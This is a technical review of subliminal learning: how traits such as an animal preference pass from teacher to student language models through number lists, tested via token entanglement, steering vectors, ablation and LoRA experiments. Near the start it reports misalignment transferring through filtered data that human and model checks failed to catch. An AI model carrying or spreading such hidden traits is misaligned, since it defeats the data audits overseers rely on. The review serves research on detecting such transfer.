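# Behavioural transfer without a located mechanism: can several weak directions carry a bias that single-direction probes miss?

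## What does it mean for a trait to transfer, and for its mechanism to be found?

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a behavioural trait from one language model to another through training data that has no visible connection to the trait. It can occur during distillation, the common practice of training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. In their best-known example, a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists then names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

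### The owl experiment

The experiment starts from one unbiased model, the reference model. In the standard version, the teacher is this model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) follows the original design closely and gives its system prompt for cats, which begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The user asks for something unrelated to animals, such as continuing the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers.

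A filter then discards every completion that is badly formatted or contains anything other than numbers and separators. Nief and colleagues keep 10,000 examples per dataset. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model, the student, on these examples without the system prompt about cats. They then ask the student 50 differently worded preference questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", sample 100 answers to each, and count how many contain the word "cat".

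Cloud and colleagues compared their students with the reference model and with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without any trait prompt. With GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, against 12% for the control student, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning. The researchers also made a teacher misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful answers. Students trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations such as 666.

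The filter may have missed signs of the trait. Cloud and colleagues checked many examples by hand and asked language models to spot the trait in the data, but neither method worked reliably. Showing the data to a model in its prompt, without any training, did not reveal the trait either.

In the comments on the forum version of Cloud, Le and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning*, a member of the team wrote that they could not get "wealth seeking behavior" to transfer, and that a student trained on numbers from an owl-preferring teacher might come to favour other birds as well. A reader who had replicated the owl result on GPT-4.1 nano reported that the student also answered "owl" more often when asked for its *least* favourite animal (about 1% of the time, up from almost never) and when asked to choose any three-letter word. Part of what looks like a preference may therefore be a greater tendency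 to produce the word.

### Why the starting weights matter

Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed the behaviour of a GPT-4.1 nano student but not of a student built on Qwen2.5, a model from another developer. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer usually failed between different GPT models as well. It worked between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both were developed from the same saved weights. The numbers therefore seem to contain patterns that affect only a model with the right starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher behaves much like a random network when it writes numbers. On this account, it scrambles its bias into small shifts in the output, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the same bias from those shifts. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within each response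 destroys the effect.

The rule is not absolute. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes sentiment towards targets such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom passing between model families through filtered prose answers to ordinary requests. The paper suggests that subtle word correlations shared by many models may carry the sentiment, so this case may have little in common with the transfer of a preference for owls through number sequences.

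Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why shared weights matter. It assumes that the teacher was produced from the reference model by one small step of gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter to lower the loss, a measure of error. The student starts from the same reference model and takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. That step cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss used to train the teacher. The teacher's outputs on number prompts differ from the student's only because of the teacher's step, so training the student to match them moves its parameters partly in the direction of that step or, in the worst case, at right angles to it.

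In the forum discussion, Cloud pointed out that the theorem covers only single training steps, on the teacher's full output scores rather than sampled text, with unfiltered data. The language-model experiments meet none of these conditions. A teacher that gets its bias from a system prompt has not taken a training step at all, although fine-tuned teachers produce the effect too. One reader objected that "at worst at right angles" is compatible with no transfer, and Cloud agreed that the theorem alone would not have led anyone to predict the owl result.

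Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the argument holds over longer training, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify the digits. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to copy the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it classifies real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At each step, the authors compared the gradient of the copying task with the gradient that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When the authors removed the shared component from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, while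 the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. In this network, a very weak alignment repeated over many steps was enough to transfer the trait. This result explains how the weights are updated, but not what changes in the student's activations, where most searches for a mechanism look.

### What the search tools measure

These language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, this vector has 2,304 entries.

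A direction is a vector of length one in the activation space of one layer. The model's position along it is the projection, the dot product of the activation and the direction. In a toy residual stream with only three entries, the activation *h* = (2, 1, 2) and the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) give a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.0.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples while the model stays fixed. If the weights are *u* and the threshold is 1.5, the probe classifies the toy activation as "owl".

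A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour towards a trait. Adding 3*u* turns *h* into (3.8, 3.4, 2) and raises the projection to 5.0. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compute the teacher's vector by averaging the residual stream over many prompts with the trait instruction and subtracting the average with a neutral instruction.

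Ablation, by contrast, removes a component. Setting the projection on *u* to zero leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2). But the projection may never be zero in normal operation, and an unusual value can by itself break the model. When Blank and colleagues ablate a direction in the student, they therefore reset the projection to its value in the reference model. If that value is 0.5, the toy activation becomes (1.1, −0.2, 2), and the part at right angles to *u* does not change.

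The unembedding, the matrix at the end of the model, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of that vector with the last activation gives the token's score, or logit. There are many more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and raising one score tends to raise others. *It's Owl in the Numbers* bases its explanation of subliminal learning on such couplings, like the one between "owl" and "087", and calls them token entanglement.

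*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix *W*₀ and trains only a correction, so that *W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* is their width (the rank) and *α* sets the size of the correction. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open-weight models. This choice matters a good deal, since Nief and colleagues found that transfer first grows and then shrinks as the rank goes up, and disappears when they train all the weights. The rank limits each matrix separately, and a model has many matrices, so a low rank does not by itself mean that the trait occupies few directions.

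### Reading, inducing and removing

The claim that a trait "is" a direction could mean that a probe can read the trait from activations, that adding the direction makes an unbiased model show the trait, or that removing the direction stops the behaviour. Each claim needs its own experiment, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe a clear case in which a direction can be used to read a property but not to induce it. They gave Gemma 3 4B stories about gambling and investment in which a gain or loss was either still open or already settled. A direction at layer 18, built from 756 matched pairs of prompts, separated open from settled outcomes on prompts not used to build it. Adding the direction while the model chose its next wager had almost no effect on the wager. The median change was zero at every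 strength they tried, and pushing in the opposite direction did not reverse the small average shifts.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 2-2B when they asked it about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished invented entities from real ones without error. Yet adding the direction that separated the two made the model refuse *less* often and invent answers more often. For another behaviour, wrapping output in code-formatting marks, a single direction both detected the habit and switched it off completely. Both studies show that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence about what drives behaviour, though neither involves subliminal learning.

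A direction can also induce a behaviour when added without removing it when ablated, or the reverse. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) discuss experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, and they distinguish activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it. Suppose a student has two directions, either of which is enough to produce "owl". Adding either to the reference model would induce the preference, but ablating one in the student would change nothing, because the other would still produce it. If the preference needs both directions together, adding one does nothing and ablating either removes the preference. A researcher who runs only one kind of test, on one direction at a time, could miss the mechanism in either case. Real networks are usually less clear-cut.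 Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect when researchers disabled the main one, so a real cause can look weaker than it is.

### When a mechanism counts as not located

In this report, "transfer without a located mechanism" means a reliable change in behaviour that researchers have tried to explain by both token entanglement and steering with a single vector, and that neither explains. The definition requires both tests so that it excludes experiments in which researchers made little effort to find a mechanism.

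The behavioural half of this definition requires the student to beat both of Cloud and colleagues' baselines, the reference model and the control student. The control student is needed because training on any list of numbers may disturb a model's answers about animals. The result should also hold over repeated runs, because according to *Subliminal Steering* (2026) a topic can transfer strongly with one random seed and hardly at all with another. The system prompt used in the evaluation matters too. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the evaluation used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The untrained model named wolves in 8.9% of answers. With the empty prompt, a search for the mechanism would have had very little behaviour to explain.

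If a study reports transfer but examines only the vocabulary, or only a probe, the mechanism is untested rather than missing, and it may be perfectly ordinary. Many other results are partial. When Blank and colleagues reset a single direction in their students, more than half of the trait-related behaviour went away, which is strong evidence for that direction but leaves the rest unexplained. *Beyond Owls* (2026) compares students that had picked up a numerical task with a steering vector tuned directly for that task. The vector did about as well as the students on the whole-number inputs it was fitted to, but clearly worse on values in between. In such cases it is useful to report how much of the behaviour the vector reproduces or removes, and on which inputs.

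It is an open question what to conclude when both searches have been run properly and most of the behaviour is still unexplained. The question arises in *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, where a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions transferred in seven of eight models, but steering tests on those models gave five different patterns of result. One possibility is distributed encoding, in which several directions, layers or token positions carry the trait jointly and none accounts for most of it alone. Some of these directions might interact, so that two together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A simpler possibility is that a single direction carries the trait and the search missed it because it used the wrong layer, the wrong prompt or too few examples. A single-direction probe would find little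 in either case, so telling them apart takes experiments that act on several directions at once and compare the joint effect with the separate ones.

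## Do linked tokens explain how the trait transfers?

An early explanation of the owl result places the link between owls and numbers in the unembedding, at the end of the model. The unembedding has one vector, or row, for each token. These vectors overlap because a space of a few thousand dimensions can hold only a few thousand vectors at right angles to one another, and the vocabulary is many times larger. Researchers call this constraint the softmax bottleneck, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

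Suppose a toy model has two dimensions, and the row for "owl" is (1, 0), the row for "087" is (0.28, 0.96) and the row for "412" is (−0.28, 0.96). Adding (2, 0) to the last activation raises the logit of "owl" by 2. It also raises the logit of "087" by 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 and lowers that of "412" by the same amount. Conversely, adding 2 × (0.28, 0.96) raises the logit of "087" by 2 and that of "owl" by 0.56.

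Zur and colleagues base their hypothesis in *It's Owl in the Numbers* on this symmetry. The instruction to love owls raises the probability of "owl" in everything the teacher writes, including lists of numbers. The probability of "087" rises with it, so "087" turns up slightly more often in the training data. The student learns to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises its probability of "owl". Any particular number is rare, but on this account the teacher's roughly 30,000 samples are enough for a small excess to have an effect.

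The bottleneck does not guarantee strong couplings. One reader of the post pointed out that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. If "owl" and "087" overlap a lot, it must be because of where training happened to place their rows.

### What prompting with a number shows

To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt to love owls and asked for its favourite animal. They set aside the obvious answer, "owl", and picked out the number tokens with the highest probability. They then reversed the test, without any training, by telling the model to love a number and asking for its favourite animal. The prompt to love 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely tokens, and the prompt to love 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%.

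This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7 of them. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions. In the datasets from the original experiments, most animals' entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in other animals' lists.

If rare numbers carry the trait, preventing the teacher from writing them should stop the transfer. When the researchers let a GPT-4.1 nano teacher use only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that low-probability tokens contribute to the transfer but do not fully explain it.

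The prompting result does not directly test the unembedding. If two tokens have overlapping unembedding rows, their probabilities should rise together at the same position. In the experiment, the number is in the system prompt, and the animal's probability rises many tokens later, so any layer of the model could have connected the two.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured the overlap and the behaviour separately for 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. The similarity between an animal's row and a number's row correlated only weakly with how strongly a prompt about that number favoured the animal, averaging 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70B model. Velmurugan also checked whether the numbers favoured by an animal prompt were the ones that favoured the animal in return. The agreement was weak but positive in both Llama models (0.11 and 0.08). It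 was slightly negative (about −0.05) in two small Qwen3 models, which split a three-digit number into three tokens, so they have no single row for "087".

A comparison in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) also suggests that overlap is not enough. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B have almost identical unembeddings (correlation 0.979). Yet telling the model to love a number raised the probability of 18 out of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned version and 1 out of 20 in the base version. The base model may not treat "you love" as an instruction, but in that case the prompting effect depends on how earlier layers process the prompt as well as on output geometry.

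### Training without the entangled numbers

Prompting is only a proxy for training. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, tested the hypothesis on student models. In one experiment they removed the entangled numbers from the data, and in another they used greedy decoding, in which the teacher always writes its most probable token, so it never samples unlikely numbers by chance. The preference still transferred in both cases. This is stronger evidence than the prompting results because the experiments remove the proposed cause and then measure the trait itself.

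The researchers themselves attribute the transfer to particular positions in the data. Suppose a teacher that prefers cats has written "482, 917, 305". At each position, the researchers give the same preceding text to teachers with other preferences, such as for owls or dogs, and check which token each would write next. Usually all the teachers would write the same token. The tokens at positions where their choices differ, about 5–18% of the total, are called divergence tokens.

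Schrodi and colleagues then trained students on complete lists but counted the prediction error at only some positions. The preference transferred when they counted only the divergence tokens, but little or nothing transferred when they counted only the other positions, which make up more than four-fifths of the data. This is partly expected, since a position where every teacher writes the same token gives little evidence of which teacher wrote the list. Still, the result shows that a number's role depends on its context. The same "917" can be a divergence token in one list and uninformative in another, which fits the earlier finding that shuffling the numbers destroys most of the effect.

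Related evidence suggests that some responses carry more of the signal than others. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each response by how much more probable it was under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones, then divided the responses into six equal groups by score. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer of the owl preference dropped sharply from the highest-scoring group to the lower ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the top group had an advantage.

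Context may matter less in some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. These lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia-160M, a small base model, and 5–36% in OLMo-1B.

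So in at least one family of small models, the frequencies of individual numbers can carry much of a preference, as the entanglement hypothesis requires. But they could do so without any overlap in the unembedding, because the student might learn the connection between the numbers and the animal in any layer.

### Early layers

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* also reports that fine-tuning a single early layer is enough for the trait to transfer. Nief and colleagues found a similar role for earlier layers using a different method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with LoRA, then switched the LoRA corrections on and off at chosen layers and tokens while the model answered. Most of the preference came back when the corrections were active only in the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) of the first half of the model, and only at the word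 "Qwen" in the default system prompt. When the corrections were active everywhere except there, the preference largely disappeared.

Nief and colleagues also copied the outputs of these early blocks from a student into an unbiased model. This induced the preference when they inserted the outputs at many different tokens, but not at the last token before the answer. The signal apparently has to pass through attention, which moves information between tokens, before it can affect the choice of animal.

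These results alone do not refute entanglement, because knowing which weights change during training does not tell us how the change favours "owl". Even if only an early layer changed, the student's last activation could move towards "087", and "owl" could still rise because the two tokens' rows overlap. The experiment that removed the entangled numbers tests this possibility more directly.

The fragility of the effect also counts against the linked-token explanation. Schrodi and colleagues found that simple paraphrases of the prompts usually suppress the transfer, even when the same biased teacher answers them. If the link lay in a fixed matrix, a teacher biased towards owls should favour "087" however the prompt is worded.

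### Looking for the link inside a small Llama model

One independent researcher looked for entanglement inside Llama 3.2 1B and did not find it. The researcher used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there, to see which tokens are becoming more likely. If a preference for dolphins raised both "dolphin" and its entangled numbers, their logits should rise together through the layers.

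The researcher compared a prompt that expressed love for an animal with a neutral prompt, using ten animals and the five numbers most entangled with each. The difference in the animal's logit between the two prompts grew by an average of 0.18 per layer. The difference for the numbers stayed nearly flat, growing by an average of 0.03 per layer with a standard deviation of 0.04.

Most of the variation in the published entanglement scores was between animals, not between numbers. For peacocks, the prompt raised the logits of all the number tokens by about 9, but for octopuses it slightly lowered even the logit of the most "entangled" number. A uniform rise doesn't affect which number the teacher writes, because the numbers' probabilities relative to one another stay the same. The most "entangled" numbers may just be the upper end of random variation around a common shift.

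This work took one night, and its author did not consider it conclusive. The author assumed that the same numbers are entangled in the 1B model as in its larger relative, and did not train a student. It is also unclear how readily Llama models pick up preferences from numbers. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, students built on Llama 3.1 8B named the target animal almost 100% of the time.

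The logit lens can also miss information that the model is already using, so a flat logit-lens curve is weak evidence that nothing is happening in the layers it covers. Velmurugan took the activation at the answer position from a prompt about one number and inserted it into a run with another number. When the activation was inserted halfway through the 70B model, the final animal scores followed it with a coefficient of 0.77, compared with 0.04 at the same relative depth in the 8B model. The logit lens, which reads activations through the unembedding, showed no clear difference between the two models.

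### Traits that do pass through the unembedding

The best evidence for vocabulary geometry comes from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), which studied a simpler trait, a raised probability for one particular token. Madl fine-tuned small teacher models, Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B, to favour a word such as "seven" or "owl". Madl then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on random text, using a loss that covered every token in the vocabulary except the chosen word. The student's probability for that word still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. For ten brand names, each a single token, it rose to 0.40 on average.

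The tokens that rose most along with the hidden word were its neighbours in the unembedding. For "seven", these were other number words. To test whether the overlap caused the leak, Madl orthogonalised the word's row by subtracting the part that lies along the neighbours' rows. In the toy model, this would change the row for "owl" from (1, 0) to (0.92, −0.27). The new row is at right angles to the row for "087", so raising "087" no longer raises "owl". In the Pythia students, the average probability of the brand names fell from 0.40 to 0.0003 or less, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

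This result alone is weak evidence that the neighbours matter. A token gets its score from its row, so damaging the row in any way might make the token less likely. Madl therefore repeated the edit with the same number of randomly chosen directions in place of the neighbours. The probability stayed at 0.40, so removing random directions was not enough to stop the leak.

The control is not perfect, because the two edits remove equal numbers of directions but not equal amounts of the row. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, 40 random directions account on average for only 4% of a vector's squared length. The directions of a token's closest neighbours account for more, so the edit leaves a shorter row, and a shorter row could make the token less competitive. Madl acknowledges this and reports two experiments that leave the row alone:

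- **Hiding the neighbours.** Leaving the 5, 20 or 100 closest neighbours out of the loss, as well as the word itself, reduced the leak from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. Leaving out equally common random tokens did not reduce it.
- **Raising the neighbours.** With no biased teacher at all, training a student to give the neighbours an extra 0.4 of probability raised the hidden word to 0.13. The same boost to random tokens had almost no effect.

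These experiments are convincing evidence that the overlap carries this kind of trait, but they give less support to the original explanation about owls and numbers. The neighbours of "seven" are "eight" and "nine", and the neighbours of "owl" include "eagle". These words overlap because their meanings are related, not because a crowded space has forced unrelated tokens together. The student here was also given the teacher's probabilities for all these words, whereas a student in the original experiment gets only numbers.

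The size of the bottleneck does not predict the leak either. If crowding were the cause, models with more dimensions for the same vocabulary should leak less. But Madl found that the leak generally grew with model size across seven Pythia models, and that Gemma-3-270M, the model with the fewest dimensions relative to its vocabulary, leaked least.

Madl also tested a setting closer to the original, in which the teacher had a favourite digit and wrote number sequences. The digit's probability in the student rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and orthogonalising its row removed the effect. Entanglement can therefore contribute to transfer when the data consist of numbers. But the effect was small, and a favourite digit is much more closely related to number sequences than a favourite animal is. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main route for preferences like the one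 for owls, and leaves open how much of the transfer is due to divergence tokens.

### What a negative test rules out

If the behaviour remains after removing the entangled numbers or orthogonalising the trait's row, the trait does not depend on that particular overlap in the unembedding matrix. Earlier layers could still link the data to the trait. Suppose the rows for "owl" and "087" are orthogonal, but some early layer has a component *z* which later layers turn into "087" when the prompt asks for numbers and into "owl" when it asks about animals. Training on lists with extra 087s would strengthen *z*, so the student would name owls more often even though every test of the unembedding matrix would come back negative.

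Accidental links of this kind could exist anywhere in a network. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, adding random noise to the shared weights of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that arbitrary connections help carry the trait, but it does not show where they are, because the researchers added the noise to many layers at once. Madl found that hiding the neighbours of the relevant words made almost no difference when the trait was a learned tendency to agree with users' false claims.

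Even where the unembedding matters, it is only the last step. In Madl's single-token experiments, the leak was just as large when the unembedding was frozen throughout training, so the student must have learned the change in earlier layers. A single direction in the activations that reach the unembedding explained 99.5% of the variation in how much each token rose. For these traits, entanglement and a steering vector describe the same mechanism.

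## How much of the transfer does one steering vector explain?

Blank and colleagues argue that a single direction also accounts for most of the transfer of preferences, such as a love of cats. They propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, that the teacher's numbers carry traces of this vector, and that training on these numbers gives the student a similar vector. In the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, they describe subliminal learning as "mediated by a single steering vector". The current text of the paper has "primarily mediated", which is more accurate because their experiments leave part of the behaviour unexplained.

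### The teacher vector and the student vector

Let *x* be a prompt that asks for numbers, and let *h* be the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's reply. The teacher vector is the average change that the trait prompt makes to the reference model:

*v*ₜ = average over *x* of [*h*(reference model, trait prompt + *x*) − *h*(reference model, neutral prompt + *x*)]

The student vector is the average change that fine-tuning makes, with a neutral system prompt in both models:

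*v*ₛ = average over *x* of [*h*(student, neutral prompt + *x*) − *h*(reference model, neutral prompt + *x*)]

Each layer has its own pair of vectors. Each vector is an average over the prompts, so it captures only the part of the change that is common to all of them. If fine-tuning moves the activations one way on some prompts and the opposite way on others, those movements cancel out.

The student vector comes entirely from prompts about numbers. If adding it to an unbiased model makes that model prefer cats, the preference can't be due to any reference to animals in the vector's construction.

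### Four tests

In the first test, Blank and colleagues repeatedly measured the cosine between the student's shift so far and the teacher vector, averaged over all layers, during the first 1,000 training steps. The cosine rose steadily for every trait, but stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Vectors for different traits overlap because they all come from number prompts, so the researchers also subtracted the part that the traits share. Each student's shift was still close to its own teacher's vector, and its cosine with other traits' teacher vectors was typically near zero. This shows that the student moves in the teacher vector's direction, but not that the movement causes its answers about cats.

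The second test added the student vector to the reference model without any fine-tuning, and the model then named the target animal significantly more often. The third test reset the fine-tuned student's projection on the student vector to the reference model's value, which removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

In the fourth test, the researchers kept the teacher's instruction to love cats but ablated the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on those numbers showed almost no preference for cats. In the converse experiment, the researchers gave the teacher no trait prompt and added the teacher vector while it wrote, and its students did pick up the preference.

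Blank and colleagues repeated the experiments with a teacher fine-tuned to favour cats using 400 questions and answers. Transfer was weaker, and the student named cats in 19.2% of answers after nine passes through the data. The vectors still explained a good deal of this transfer.

| Intervention | Teacher with a system prompt | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Add the student vector to the reference model | Clear preference, weaker than the student's in Qwen | 58% of the student's preference |
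| Reset the student's projection on the student vector | Over 50% of the behaviour removed | Over 80% of the preference removed |
| Write the data with the teacher vector as the only source of bias | Clear transfer | 50% of the preference |
| Ablate the teacher vector while the data are written | Almost no transfer | No transfer |

The pattern was similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and with several other LoRA settings. In those other settings, resetting the student's projection removed nearly all of the effect.

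These are strong results for a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the reset did not always act on a single layer. In Gemma 3 4B, it used the vector from layer 18 and acted only there. In Qwen2.5-7B, according to the paper's appendix, it used the vector from layer 10 and reset the projection on it in every layer. If several layers each contribute a little along that direction, the Qwen test removes all their contributions together. The Qwen result therefore fits a trait that uses one direction but many layers.

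### How much is left over

Blank and colleagues found that in Qwen, adding the student vector does not produce the full preference for cats, and removing it does not eliminate the preference. They say they do not claim a complete explanation.

"Over 50%" does not mean that the vector makes up at least half of the mechanism, because percentages of answers are a poor scale for measuring this. A model's scores pass through a function that flattens out near 0% and 100%, so the same change in the scores can have a small or a large effect on the answers. The log-odds of an answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), do not have this problem.

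In one set of Qwen runs, fine-tuning raised the share of "cat" answers from 2.0% to 67.7%, which in log-odds is a rise of 4.6, from −3.9 to 0.7. Removing half of the percentage-point rise would leave the student at about 35%, or −0.6 in log-odds. An intervention can therefore remove half of the behaviour by undoing only 1.3 of the 4.6, or about 30%. A vector that passes the "over 50%" test could still leave most of the log-odds shift in place.

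For the fine-tuned teacher, adding the vector gave 58% of the preference, while removing it took away more than 80%. These shares add up to well over 100%, but that can happen without the vector interacting with anything else in the student. By the same arithmetic, if the vector and everything else simply add up in log-odds, starting from the same 2%, a vector that produces 58% of the rise on its own would take away about 90% when removed. The results don't rule out an interaction, though.

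Blank and colleagues also measured how well the reference model predicts the teacher's lists of numbers, using the average loss per token. The loss was 0.727 without the prompt about cats and 0.141 lower with it. Adding the teacher vector at the start of the reply, at half strength, lowered the loss by 0.045, or 32% of that gap. So the prompt affects the numbers in many ways that the vector, used like this, does not reproduce. Most of these other effects may have nothing to do with the preference, since ablating the vector almost stops the transfer.

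The single-vector account also does not cover one form of subliminal learning, the transfer of digit recognition between small classifiers. Blank and colleagues froze the student's weight matrices and trained only its biases. A bias is a vector that a layer adds regardless of the input, so this student could learn only steering vectors, and it did little better than guessing.

### Which animals transfer

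If the student learns a steering vector, a trait should transfer only when its vector can change the model's answers. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each animal, they measured how often Qwen named it when steered with the teacher vector, and how often a student named it after training on the teacher's numbers. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752 across the animals. Steering never made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and the preference for these animals did not transfer.

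Peacocks seemed to be an exception. Steering worked well, but the student had not picked up the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it showed the preference about as often as the steered model did. This suggests that the vector's effect predicts how strong the preference eventually becomes better than how quickly the student learns it.

Steerability also predicted transfer in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. A model steered hard enough names the animal in answer to any question, including one about its *least* favourite animal. For these two models, the researchers therefore counted only steering strengths at which the model named the animal in fewer than 10% of its answers to such negative questions.

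Something may still have passed to the student in the failed cases. In related experiments, Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, which have no recognisable meaning. The students' activations still moved along those vectors, and the students became better at predicting the steered teachers' text, but they showed no new trait. So a student trained on "frog" numbers may well learn the frog vector without starting to talk about frogs.

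The correlation might also have a common cause. If it is hard to get Qwen to name frogs at all, steering and training could both fail for that reason, even if the vector isn't responsible for the successes. Experiments that remove the vector are better evidence of whether it is responsible, but they cover far fewer traits. Some students also do not fit the pattern. In *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a vector built from subliminal data did not resemble one built directly from prompts about animal preferences. The answer-letter preference in *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* is even harder to explain with one vector.

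### Why training would install the vector

Adding the teacher vector makes the teacher's lists easier to predict, so training the student to predict them should push its activations slightly along the vector. Blank and colleagues looked for this push in the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. They averaged the gradient over 1,024 lists from a cat-loving teacher and, separately, over 1,024 neutral lists. The difference between the two averages had a small but consistent component along the teacher vector.

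Data on individual examples from Liu and colleagues also suggest a weak signal that builds up. They scored each response by how strongly it favoured the biased prompt, and measured how far one training step on that response moved the student towards the trait. The correlation between the two was between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the responses into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and the student's movement was between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of this increase is expected, because averaging over a group removes much of the noise in single responses.

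Whether a small component survives training may depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If one weight has gradients of about 1 and another has gradients of about 0.001, SGD moves the first about a thousand times as far, and a learning rate low enough to keep the first weight stable leaves the second almost unchanged. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so both weights move at a similar speed.

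Blank and colleagues found that the preference transferred with Adam but not with plain SGD, even when they adjusted the learning rates so that both reached a similar loss. They attribute the failure with SGD to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose very large gradients drown out the trait. They froze the tenth of the weights to which Adam gives the smallest steps, which are those with the largest gradients, and trained the rest with SGD at a single learning rate. The preference then transferred. Transfer may therefore depend on limiting the effect of these large gradients, which Adam does automatically.

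Transfer probably does not require Adam. *Subliminal Steering* reports transfer with plain SGD after a search over training settings, using a learning rate of 0.3 for Qwen, compared with 0.0002 for Adam. Its teachers had a stronger bias than a system prompt provides, which may have compensated for the less suitable optimiser. Nief and colleagues also obtained transfer with SGD, but Blank and colleagues could not replicate it with their settings.

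Any LoRA correction *BA* is a sum of terms, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds a multiple of one direction to the output. Nief and colleagues kept only the largest term in each matrix, and for ranks below 64 this preserved most of the preference. Researchers disagree about how far transfer depends on the rank. A matrix with one such term always adds the same direction, as a steering vector does, but the amount depends on the input. This dependence fits Nief and colleagues' earlier finding that the word "Qwen" in the system prompt acts as a switch, and it might also explain part of what a constant vector misses. Since every matrix has its own largest term, the result does not reduce the whole student to one direction.

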